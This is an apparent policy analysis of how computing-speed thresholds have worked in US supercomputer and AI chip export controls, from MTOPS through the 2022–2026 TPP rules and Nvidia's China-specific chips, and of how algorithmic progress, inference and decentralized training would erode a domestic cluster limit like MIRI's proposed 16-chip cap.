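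Officials may have raised some of the limits too early. They justified the 2002 increase by saying that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would run at close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten and found one that made such a server. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase, and the Commerce Department had not done a formal study to check it. GAO had made a similar complaint in *Export Controls* (1998) about the first Goodman study, *Building on the Basics*, which influenced the 1996 reform. It said the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that fast computers had become uncontrollable.

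### When the line reached desktops and games consoles

Congress had made the threshold harder to change. Under a 1997 law, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If officials objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The law also required a check on the computer after delivery. The president could raise the threshold, but the new one took effect only six months after he had justified it to Congress.

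President Clinton asked for a limit of 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, after a review by what is now the Bureau of Industry and Security found that widely available computers had "more than exceeded" the levels set in 1995. At the end of August, during the six-month wait, Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer. Its faster versions exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, partly because a new unit performed several operations on short numbers at once. Apple could sell them freely at home and to most allies, but a sale to China or Russia fell under a procedure meant for supercomputers. Apple used the restriction in an advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks. The problem ended in early 2000, when the 6,500 limit came into force.

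In April 2000, according to press reports at the time, Japan's trade ministry classed Sony's PlayStation 2 games console as a product with possible military uses, because its fast graphics processing might help to guide a missile. The rule was not based on MTOPS, and it required exporters to get permission to ship more than a very small quantity. Sony still launched the console in North America that October.

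Neither case did much harm, and both were over within months. They are useful mainly for showing how quickly a supercomputer's speed can become ordinary. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS by 2004, or at least 30 times the 1992 threshold. They also repeat a well-known story that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray of 958 MTOPS, less than a sixth of the speed of those desktops.

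### Linked computers and missing inspections

Raising the speed limit could keep ordinary computers out of the rules, but it did not stop people from buying many of them and linking them together, as India had done with the Param.

American officials disagreed about how much clustering mattered. In 2002 the State Department told GAO that it had made fast computers impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. GAO leaned toward the Defense Department's view, because a home-made cluster came without the manufacturer's software and took much more labour to run. The disagreement was partly about timing. Clusters were awkward in 2001, but by 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security was noting that Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

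The rules were also hard to enforce once a computer had left the country. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. (GAO (1998) counts 17 computers illegally sent to a Russian weapons laboratory.) The US government wanted them back, but after two years of negotiation it agreed to let Russia move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In China, the government decided when American officials could visit, and by January 2002 the officials still had more than 700 checks to do, some of them on computers that were by then too slow for the rules to cover.

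### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a new measure agreed with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons. MTOPS counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly for video and sound, so it could overstate their scientific usefulness by as much as a factor of two. It also did not distinguish a collection of cheap processors from a specially designed vector supercomputer, whose processors apply each instruction to a long row of numbers.

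The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = weight × peak speed at 64 bits, in trillions of FLOP/s

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, roughly reflecting how much of their peak speed each kind achieved on real work. A machine's score is the sum of its processors' weighted speeds. The new threshold was 0.75, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion FLOP/s and an ordinary cluster only above 2.5 trillion. The Bureau chose this threshold partly because Chinese clusters could already reach it. The change therefore exempted most linked computers rather than solving the problem of how to control them, and kept the controls on special-order machines that few companies could make.

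The same rule shows how hard it is to keep such numbers up to date. One passage in the regulations still mentioned 500 MTOPS, a figure the Bureau admits it had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising others. A separate limit for countries under terrorism controls was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s.

APP is still in use, with higher thresholds, but it would be a bad measure for AI. An H100 scores about 20 even at the lower weight, which is 27 times the 2006 limit, but a chip that did no 64-bit arithmetic would score zero however quickly it trained models. Officials removed arithmetic on shorter numbers from the formula in 2006 because it mattered little to weapons designers, but AI developers now rely on it, and TPP counts it again.

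### What carries over to a limit at home

None of these rules restricted what an American could own. The closest thing to a domestic rule in the record is the State Department's 1985 discussion of who could log in. American officials had persuaded Japan to keep Soviet-bloc nationals away from supercomputers, and they wanted an equivalent policy for the 65 machines in the United States. Most agencies supported banning these users completely from government computers. They put off a decision on university and private machines until they had consulted academics, some of whom they expected to object on grounds of scientific freedom. They also endorsed voluntary security guidelines, but the National Science Foundation said there were too many remote terminals to secure them all.

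A domestic regulator would have powers that the export officials lacked. It could require owners to register computers they already had, and it could search a building without asking a foreign government, which might refuse, as India did when it rejected surprise inspections of a single weather computer. The backlog of 700 checks in China is therefore poor evidence about inspections in California, but much better evidence about MIRI's agreement, which depends on the United States and China inspecting each other's data centers.

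The record is also a poor guide to cost. Export rules cost American companies some sales, though there were few to lose at the top of the range. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one. A domestic limit, which has no close precedent in the MTOPS years, would affect everyone who uses such machines in the world's largest computing market.

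MIRI's 16-chip limit covers linked computers on paper, because it applies to whole clusters. Enforcing it would still require knowing where the individual chips went, which officials rarely knew under the export system. MIRI also warns that its limit might have to fall to 8 chips, whereas all seven revisions of the MTOPS threshold raised it, usually after manufacturers had complained or ordinary products had caught up. This history therefore offers no example of a government taking away computing speed that people already had.

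## How AI chip export rules have worked since 2022 and what chip makers did

In October 2022 the United States again set speed thresholds for computer exports, this time for AI chips going to China. It has rewritten the rules several times since, and Nvidia has repeatedly responded with a chip just under the new limit. The rules are therefore good evidence of how manufacturers react to a speed threshold, but weak evidence about users in the United States, who could still buy any chip because the restrictions depend on the buyer's country.

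| Date | Line | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 4,800 (trillion operations per second × bits), with links of 600 gigabytes per second | Chips sent to China or Macau |
| October 2023 | 4,800 TPP, or less for dense data-center chips | Chips sent to about 40 countries |
| January 2025, never enforced | 790 million TPP | Most countries' total purchases through 2027 |
| January 2026 | 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth | Chips below both may qualify for a licence to China |
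| November 2026 | 12 million TPP | Computing that a foreign data center provides to Chinese and other restricted companies |

### October 2022 and the A800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two speed thresholds. It had to score at least 4,800 for arithmetic on an early version of TPP. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). Slow links should make a chip poor at training large models.

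Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which followed in 2023, did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, but Nvidia cut its links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

The slower links did not matter very much. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers hid much of the delay by arranging the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2023 that some chips outside the first rule were nearly as good for training AI as the ones it covered.

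### October 2023 and performance density

The next rule dropped the test for links and kept the arithmetic line at 4,800, now expressed in TPP. That was enough to catch the A800 and H800. But a buyer could still have ordered a larger number of small chips, so the Bureau added a measure of how much speed a chip packs into its silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only silicon with the non-planar transistors used in advanced chips counts toward the area. The rule then sorts data-center chips into two groups:

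| Group | TPP and density | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Less powerful | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies the Bureau and waits 25 days for an objection |

Nvidia's L4, for example, is a small data-center chip with a TPP of only about 1,940. But its area is about 294 square millimetres, so its density is 6.6, which puts it in the same group as the H100, a chip eight times as fast.

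To avoid both groups, a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needed a density below 3.2. Above 2,400, the density had to be below 1.6, which is impossible for a chip made from one piece of silicon because standard lithography machines can print a piece of at most 858 square millimetres. At a density of 1.6, a piece that size has a TPP of only 1,373. For ordinary single-piece designs, the ceiling for selling a data-center chip to China without notifying the US government was therefore 2,400, half the headline figure of 4,800.

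The density test also makes it expensive to replace one fast chip with several slow ones. Matching an H100 with chips at a density of 3.2 takes about 4,945 square millimetres of silicon, six times the H100's area. The test doesn't apply below 1,600 TPP, so a company could still combine ten very small, dense chips to match one H100's speed. Officials probably left this gap because each chip would need its own memory and links.

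Nvidia responded with the H20, which it began selling in China in 2024. The H20 has the same area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, but Nvidia disabled most of its arithmetic capacity. This brought its TPP down to 2,368 and its density to 2.9, just under both relevant limits. Nvidia kept the links between chips at full speed and gave the H20 more memory than the original H100 (96 gigabytes instead of 80), with higher bandwidth. That made it useful for inference, which often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating.

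### Why a gaming card crossed the line

Nvidia's RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but it contains circuits for AI arithmetic, which games use to sharpen images and generate extra frames. It can perform about 660.6 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore:

660.6 × 8 = 5,285

The fastest gaming card's processing performance was already above 4,800 in 2022, but the first rule didn't cover it because it had no fast links to other chips. When the Bureau removed the link test to deal with the A800, the rule covered this card too.

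The Bureau had tried to protect consumer products. The rule exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, whatever their density, if their TPP is below 4,800. Above that limit, a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing lets an exporter send consumer-grade chips to China after the same 25-day notice, provided the buyer isn't military. For many other countries, the exception requires no notice. An RTX 4090 could therefore qualify for export to China, but its maker would have to rely on officials not objecting.

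Nvidia chose to make a slower card, the RTX 4090D, which it launched in China in December 2023. The card has 11 percent fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090, which gives it a TPP of about 4,707 at the same clock speed. Nvidia said it was about 5 percent slower in demanding games.

For the next generation, Nvidia found a way to comply that affected gaming less. The RTX 5090D, from early 2025, has as many graphics cores as the unrestricted RTX 5090, but Nvidia limited its AI arithmetic. Its advertised speed at 4 bits with sparsity is 2,375 trillion operations per second, down from 3,352. Halving the lower number to remove sparsity and multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of 4,750. The limit would reduce peak speed for training a model by almost 30 percent, but players would notice little difference.

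| Chip for China | What Nvidia reduced | Figure that mattered | Line | Margin below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Links between chips | 400 gigabytes per second | 600 | 33% |
| H20 | Arithmetic | 2,368 TPP | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| RTX 4090D | Processing cores | 4,707 TPP | 4,800 | 1.9% |
| RTX 5090D | AI arithmetic only | 4,750 TPP | 4,800 | 1.0% |

The Bureau also said it would not treat a network router or a DNA sequencer as a computer just because it contained a fast chip. But it refused to exempt a general-purpose computer containing a single controlled chip, because exporters could then have avoided the rule by putting chips into larger machines before shipping them.

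### The H20 write-down

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the export limits, but in April 2025 officials told the company that the chip needed a licence after all, citing its memory bandwidth and links to other chips. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the order. It took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and couldn't deliver another $2.5 billion of H20s. It expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the following quarter. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, its own chip for China.

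By August the government had reversed its decision and agreed to license H20 exports in return for 15 percent of the revenue, but by then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chips Nvidia made for China. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025.

The write-down is a cost of regulation, but it came mainly from a sudden change to the rules. A manufacturer that knows a threshold will stay in place for several years can plan its products and stock around it. However, the Bureau argued in 2023 that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips. Announcing a domestic limit in advance would also give buyers time to stockpile.

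The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) argues more broadly that US companies need revenue from China to fund research and stay ahead. It says China accounted for 35 percent of US chip sales in 2022, but that figure covers all chips, and the AI rules restrict only some of them. Nvidia's annual reports show its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rising from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent over that period because sales elsewhere grew faster.

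Nvidia could also grow without China. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103 percent in a year. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-center computing revenue from China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Nvidia might have sold more with China open, but it plainly still had enough money for research under the controls. This was partly luck, because demand elsewhere was rising fast enough for other buyers to take much of the supply. A smaller chip maker, or Nvidia itself in a slump, might have fared much worse.

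### A limit for each country

These thresholds all applied to single chips. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the total computing power most countries could buy at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Close allies would have had no such cap, and the government could have approved particular operators to exceed it. Small orders would have had a separate allowance of 26.9 million TPP per customer each year, or about 1,700 H100s.

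A cap on the total computing power a country can import removes most of the benefit of designing a slower chip, because two chips at half speed use as much of the allowance as one at full speed. But someone has to track every shipment, and a company in a country near its cap could be unable to buy chips because of what other buyers there had bought.

American companies and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so its effects were never tested. The administration formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

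### January 2026: a line drawn around existing chips

The next rule let faster chips into China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which they would normally have refused before. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, less than half a percent below the limit, so this time officials seem to have fitted the threshold to the product.

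The rule was also meant to prevent another round of special designs. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule. The exporter must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

Two other conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay any US order, and it may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to US customers. Export controls can therefore make chips easier to get in the United States, whereas a domestic limit would restrict American buyers.

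The change had produced little visible business by November, when Nvidia still excluded China from its data-center forecast. A licence also doesn't help if the buyer's government objects to the purchase.

### November 2026: renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of American AI chips, and data centers there sold computing time to customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This looked legal because, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that export rules did not cover computing provided as a service, since the customer receives no chip.

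A rule released in mid-November 2026 closed most of this route. An exporter now needs a licence to supply AI chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data center that will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit equals about 758 H100s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that corresponds to about 1.1 megawatts. In its 2025 guidance, the Bureau had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

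Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the limit if the sites share work over a network, because their TPP is added together. The rule also covers chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data center that starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company needs a licence even if it bought the chips lawfully for another purpose.

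To enforce this, the Bureau expects sellers to check their customers' customers. A data center operator must provide evidence of who owns or controls the companies renting from it. If it won't, the law presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, so a Chinese shopping site could keep renting chips to rank its goods.

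The limit allows substantial AI work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which 758 H100s could supply in about five months. Under MIRI's usual assumptions, the same chips would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold of its ban in 15 days. The Bureau is trying to deny Chinese companies the largest training runs, so its limit can be 47 times MIRI's limit of 16 H100s.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centers that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. In early December the rule was in force, but the Bureau could still revise it.

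It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which officials consider likely diversion points. Shipments to about 40 other countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American-owned recipients in the five countries are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

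The rules also affect some companies with no connection to China. Foundries, the factories that make chips for other firms, now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has the right status. Holland & Knight warns in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that designers based in Israel can't get one form of that status and face immediate disruption unless the US government has already approved them individually.

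The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because chips there have not left the country. Under the rule, a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without a licence, even though 800 in Malaysia would require one.

### Smuggling and Chinese chips

Some buyers ignored the rules. In December 2025 US prosecutors said a network had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A much bigger allegation concerns Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says some of those chips may have gone to China, but nobody has shown how many.

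The rules also encouraged Chinese manufacturers, a possibility the Bureau had acknowledged in 2023. The leading Chinese AI chip of 2025 was Huawei's Ascend 910C, with a TPP of about 12,500, around four-fifths of an H100's. Huawei made up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and has about 1.7 times the peak speed of a 72-chip Nvidia GB200 rack, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it needs about four times the power.

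Production was the tighter constraint. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them had been 910Cs, they would have equalled about 160,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. China would surely have built its own AI chips even without the controls, but it had much less reason to buy slower domestic chips while Nvidia could supply it freely.

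A domestic limit would create different pressures than export rules do. An American company with 24 H100s could not avoid MIRI's draft rule by buying Huawei chips, because the rule would count those too. Smuggling under the export rules is a closer parallel, because MIRI's rule would also make chips worth more to people who can't get them openly.

### Lines that move and lines in software

Officials have had to keep rewriting the thresholds, so some people have proposed thresholds that adjust automatically. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, suggested a "rolling technical threshold". The United States would let China buy chips at most slightly better than the best that Chinese companies could mass-produce. It would also try to limit China's total AI computing power to a tenth of America's.

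Chinese buyers would then have a reason to keep choosing American chips, and the limit would rise only when China could make better ones. An H200 has about 27 percent more TPP than Huawei's 910C, so it might have qualified, depending on how officials defined "slightly". Officials would have to estimate how many chips Huawei makes and how good they are, which Huawei has strong reasons to hide. The method also doesn't work for a domestic safety limit, because the danger from a training run doesn't depend on what foreign competitors can make.

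The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) was meant to help foundries and packaging companies comply with the chip controls. A foundry can't easily verify what a customer's chip will do, so the rule presumes that advanced chips are restricted. One way to overcome the presumption was to have an approved company confirm that the packaged chip contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that limit was scheduled to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

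A fixed schedule gives manufacturers plenty of notice and requires no intelligence about China. But its thresholds can be wrong, because officials chose the 2029 figure in 2025 without knowing what a 40-billion-transistor chip would be able to do.

A draft rule from March 2026 would instead have required software to stop small installations of chips from being joined into larger ones. Enforcing MIRI's 16-chip limit would take something close to this, because connecting two lawful clusters can create an unlawful one. But the owner could tamper with this software, as with on-chip controls. The November rule handles linking through paperwork, counting linked sites together and requiring the seller to investigate.

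### Evidence of distortion

Chip makers reduce the capabilities that a rule limits and preserve as much of the rest as they can. Nvidia slowed the A800's links without reducing its arithmetic speed, and later cut the H20's arithmetic speed without reducing its memory. How much this hurts users depends on how closely the rule's measure matches the work that officials want to stop. Limiting AI arithmetic on the RTX 5090D had very little effect on players. The H800 and H20 are much worse than the H100 for physical simulations because Nvidia also cut their 64-bit speed from the H100's 67 trillion operations per second to about 1 trillion.

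MIRI's draft limits a cluster's memory as well as its speed, and the H20 shows the effect. Under a speed limit alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s outside a declared facility, since together they have less TPP than 16 H100s. They would have about eight times as much memory as the H100s, enough to run very large models. The draft's memory cap of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster reduces the number to 13. The cap therefore stops the best-known way of designing around a speed limit, but it also restricts machines that have a lot of memory and little speed.

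A limit on clusters would probably change the design of servers more than the design of chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so seven have a slightly lower total than 16 H100s, while the eight in Nvidia's standard B200 server have a total 14 percent higher. Under MIRI's limit, a manufacturer would have an obvious reason to sell a server with seven chips, or with eight slightly slower ones that have less memory, to customers who wanted to keep the machine in their own building. Nvidia made special chips for China when China supplied between an eighth and a fifth of its revenue, so it would very likely do the same for American offices and laboratories if enough of them wanted to buy.

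Export rules don't show how buyers would respond to a rule limiting the most powerful chips to secure facilities. Buyers in China had to choose between a slower chip, a rented one, a smuggled one and a Chinese one, while MIRI's draft would let an American laboratory keep its fast chips if it moved them to a declared facility. The export rules also provide little evidence about the cost of compliance. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the 2022 controls affected tens of millions of components, software products and other items, each needing analysis or marking. Another feared that small companies would give up lawful sales to be safe. For the January 2026 change, the Bureau estimated 28.3 extra hours of paperwork a year across the whole industry. That covers filling in about 100 more application forms, but not the laboratory tests or the cost of investigating customers.

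## How long a fixed speed limit keeps its effect

Export officials kept rewriting their limits because manufacturers designed chips to get around them. A domestic limit would weaken even if every manufacturer and owner obeyed it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same AI capability from less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls these efficiency gains the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation based on computing power.

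Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend them for some purposes but accept that better methods make them less effective over time. Whether a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would stay effective for months or for decades depends mostly on how fast those methods improve.

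### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of capability. MIRI's figure of 3 times a year, meaning the requirement falls to a third, comes from a 2024 study. Newer estimates are mostly higher, and all of them are very uncertain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training FLOP, F, in this way:

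C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the FLOP needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). Ho and colleagues estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6.

The weak point is k, which they could estimate only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The central estimates for the three generations are factors of 4, 5 and 20 a year, and the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

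*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, gives a much higher figure. For each level of test performance, the author measured how quickly the least computation any model had needed to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

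Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, criticized this method in the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He pointed out that the rates for individual levels varied wildly (from about 2 to about 30,000) and that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests. He also suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and still got a median of 16, though the average fell to 44. Shah conceded that point and agreed that 3 times a year is too low for this kind of progress.

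Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, though it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". None of the estimates fully captures improvements in post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, because companies publish little about how much computation it takes.

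### Whether small clusters benefit as much

These rates describe the whole industry, and an owner of 16 chips might not benefit as much. Developers often reduce the computation needed to train small models through distillation, which means training them on a larger model's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability for about 3 percent of the computation. Because distillation requires a more capable model to learn from, it helps people catch up with the best existing models but is much less useful for going beyond them.

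This distinction matters for MIRI's draft, which mainly aims to prevent systems far more capable than today's. A ban on large training runs would stop the supply of new teacher models, although people could still learn from existing ones. The catch-up rates of 16 or more therefore probably overstate how quickly the draft's limit would stop preventing such systems. They are more relevant to a government that wants to keep an existing capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, away from small groups.

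Some improvements also save more computation at larger scales. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of the measured progress depends on scale in this way, companies with enormous clusters have received most of the benefit.

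The same experiments suggest a rate of only 2.23 times a year for training runs of 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about ten weeks. That would be the most relevant estimate for a small cluster if it were reliable. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and it leaves out post-training.

### When 16 chips become one

Suppose that an authority allows 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities because it is satisfied with what an owner could train on them in two years. To keep that capability out of reach as methods improve, it has to reduce the limit at the same rate. The time until 16 chips become one is:

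years = ln(16) ÷ ln(yearly rate)

At 3 times a year, this is 2.77 ÷ 1.10, or about 2.5 years. The table also shows how long it would take before 16 H100s could match, in a two-year run, the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under MIRI's usual assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, so training methods would have to become 500 times as efficient.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Basis | Until the limit falls from 16 chips to 1 | Until 16 chips could match 2025's largest runs |
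|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 times | Small experiments, extrapolated | 3.5 years | 7.7 years |
| 3 times | 2024 estimate | 2.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | Capability scale, late 2025 | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 times | Best guess from survey | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 16 times | Median for catching up | 1 year | 2.2 years |

The calculation assumes that research continues at its recent pace, that the savings apply equally to small and large models, and that 16 was the right number at the start. If the original limit had a large safety margin, the authority could leave it alone until progress had used up the margin. But a tenfold margin would last only about two years if progress is threefold a year, and one year if it is tenfold.

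Higher limits also lose their effect over time. Aguirre would require a remote governor's permission for clusters of about 1,000 H100s. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, his threshold would have to drop to MIRI's 16 H100s in just under four years to keep restricting the same capability.

### Faster chips, shorter numbers and more inference

A limit set in operations per second still holds as chips get faster, because it takes fewer of them to reach it. But a cluster that reaches the limit also gets cheaper, so the rule covers more people. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning. If that continued, a cluster at the limit, which took 16 H100s and cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $18,000 a decade later. A limit meant for institutions would by then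 cover many small businesses, as the MTOPS limits came to cover desktop computers.

Gaming cards are improving more slowly by this measure. The TPP of Nvidia's fastest card rose by about 27 percent between the 2022 and 2025 generations. At that pace, a single card would take more than 30 years to reach 16 H100-equivalents. The danger for gamers is that the limit could be lowered far enough to cover their cards, since three of the 2025 cards already exceed one H100-equivalent.

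Lower-precision arithmetic is a smaller problem. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubles the operations available under a TPP limit, but the bit length can then be halved only twice more. Going from 8 bits to 1 would multiply the operations by eight, about the same gain as two years of algorithmic progress at the slow rate of threefold a year. It is also doubtful that developers could train good models at such low precision.

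Inference, the computation used to run a trained model, is harder to deal with. Since late 2024 developers have released reasoning models, which get part of their ability from working through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times the computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that users who spend enough on running a model trained below a legal threshold might get the performance of one trained above it.

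The gains from extra inference computation have limits. One published chart showed performance still rising after a 10,000-fold increase, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also notes that most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on an older model, such as one at GPT-4's level. Getting past such plateaus takes a lot of research. A legislator could try to add inference to the training total, but that total would then depend partly on how each customer used the model.

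A speed limit restricts heavy inference better than a training threshold does, because it applies to chips whatever job they are doing. An owner of 16 H100s can't use 10,000 times as much computation on every answer without waiting a very long time. In MIRI's declared facilities, however, customers could keep running existing models on thousands of chips. If heavy inference made those models dangerous, the authority would have to restrict inference too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI (2025), treats restricting inference as a separate power that governments might need, particularly if somebody had already trained a dangerous system.

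### Training across many sites

A limit on clusters also depends on the chips for a large job being close together. Training a large model across distant sites used to be impractical because ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data center. Newer methods let each site work longer before exchanging results with the others.

INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the American start-up Prime Intellect finished training in late 2024, is a public demonstration. Contributors on three continents trained it on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is six times the approval threshold in MIRI's draft and 6 percent of the threshold for a ban. The largest runs of 2025 used about 8,000 times as much compute.

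Decentralized training is therefore a much more immediate problem for a low limit than for a high one. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days takes 130 H100s, or nine clusters of at most 16 if the slow connections between them don't slow training. Repeating one of 2025's largest runs in the same time would take about 4,100 such clusters, at a cost of about $2 billion. That many clusters would be very hard to keep secret, while nine might look like they belong to unrelated customers.

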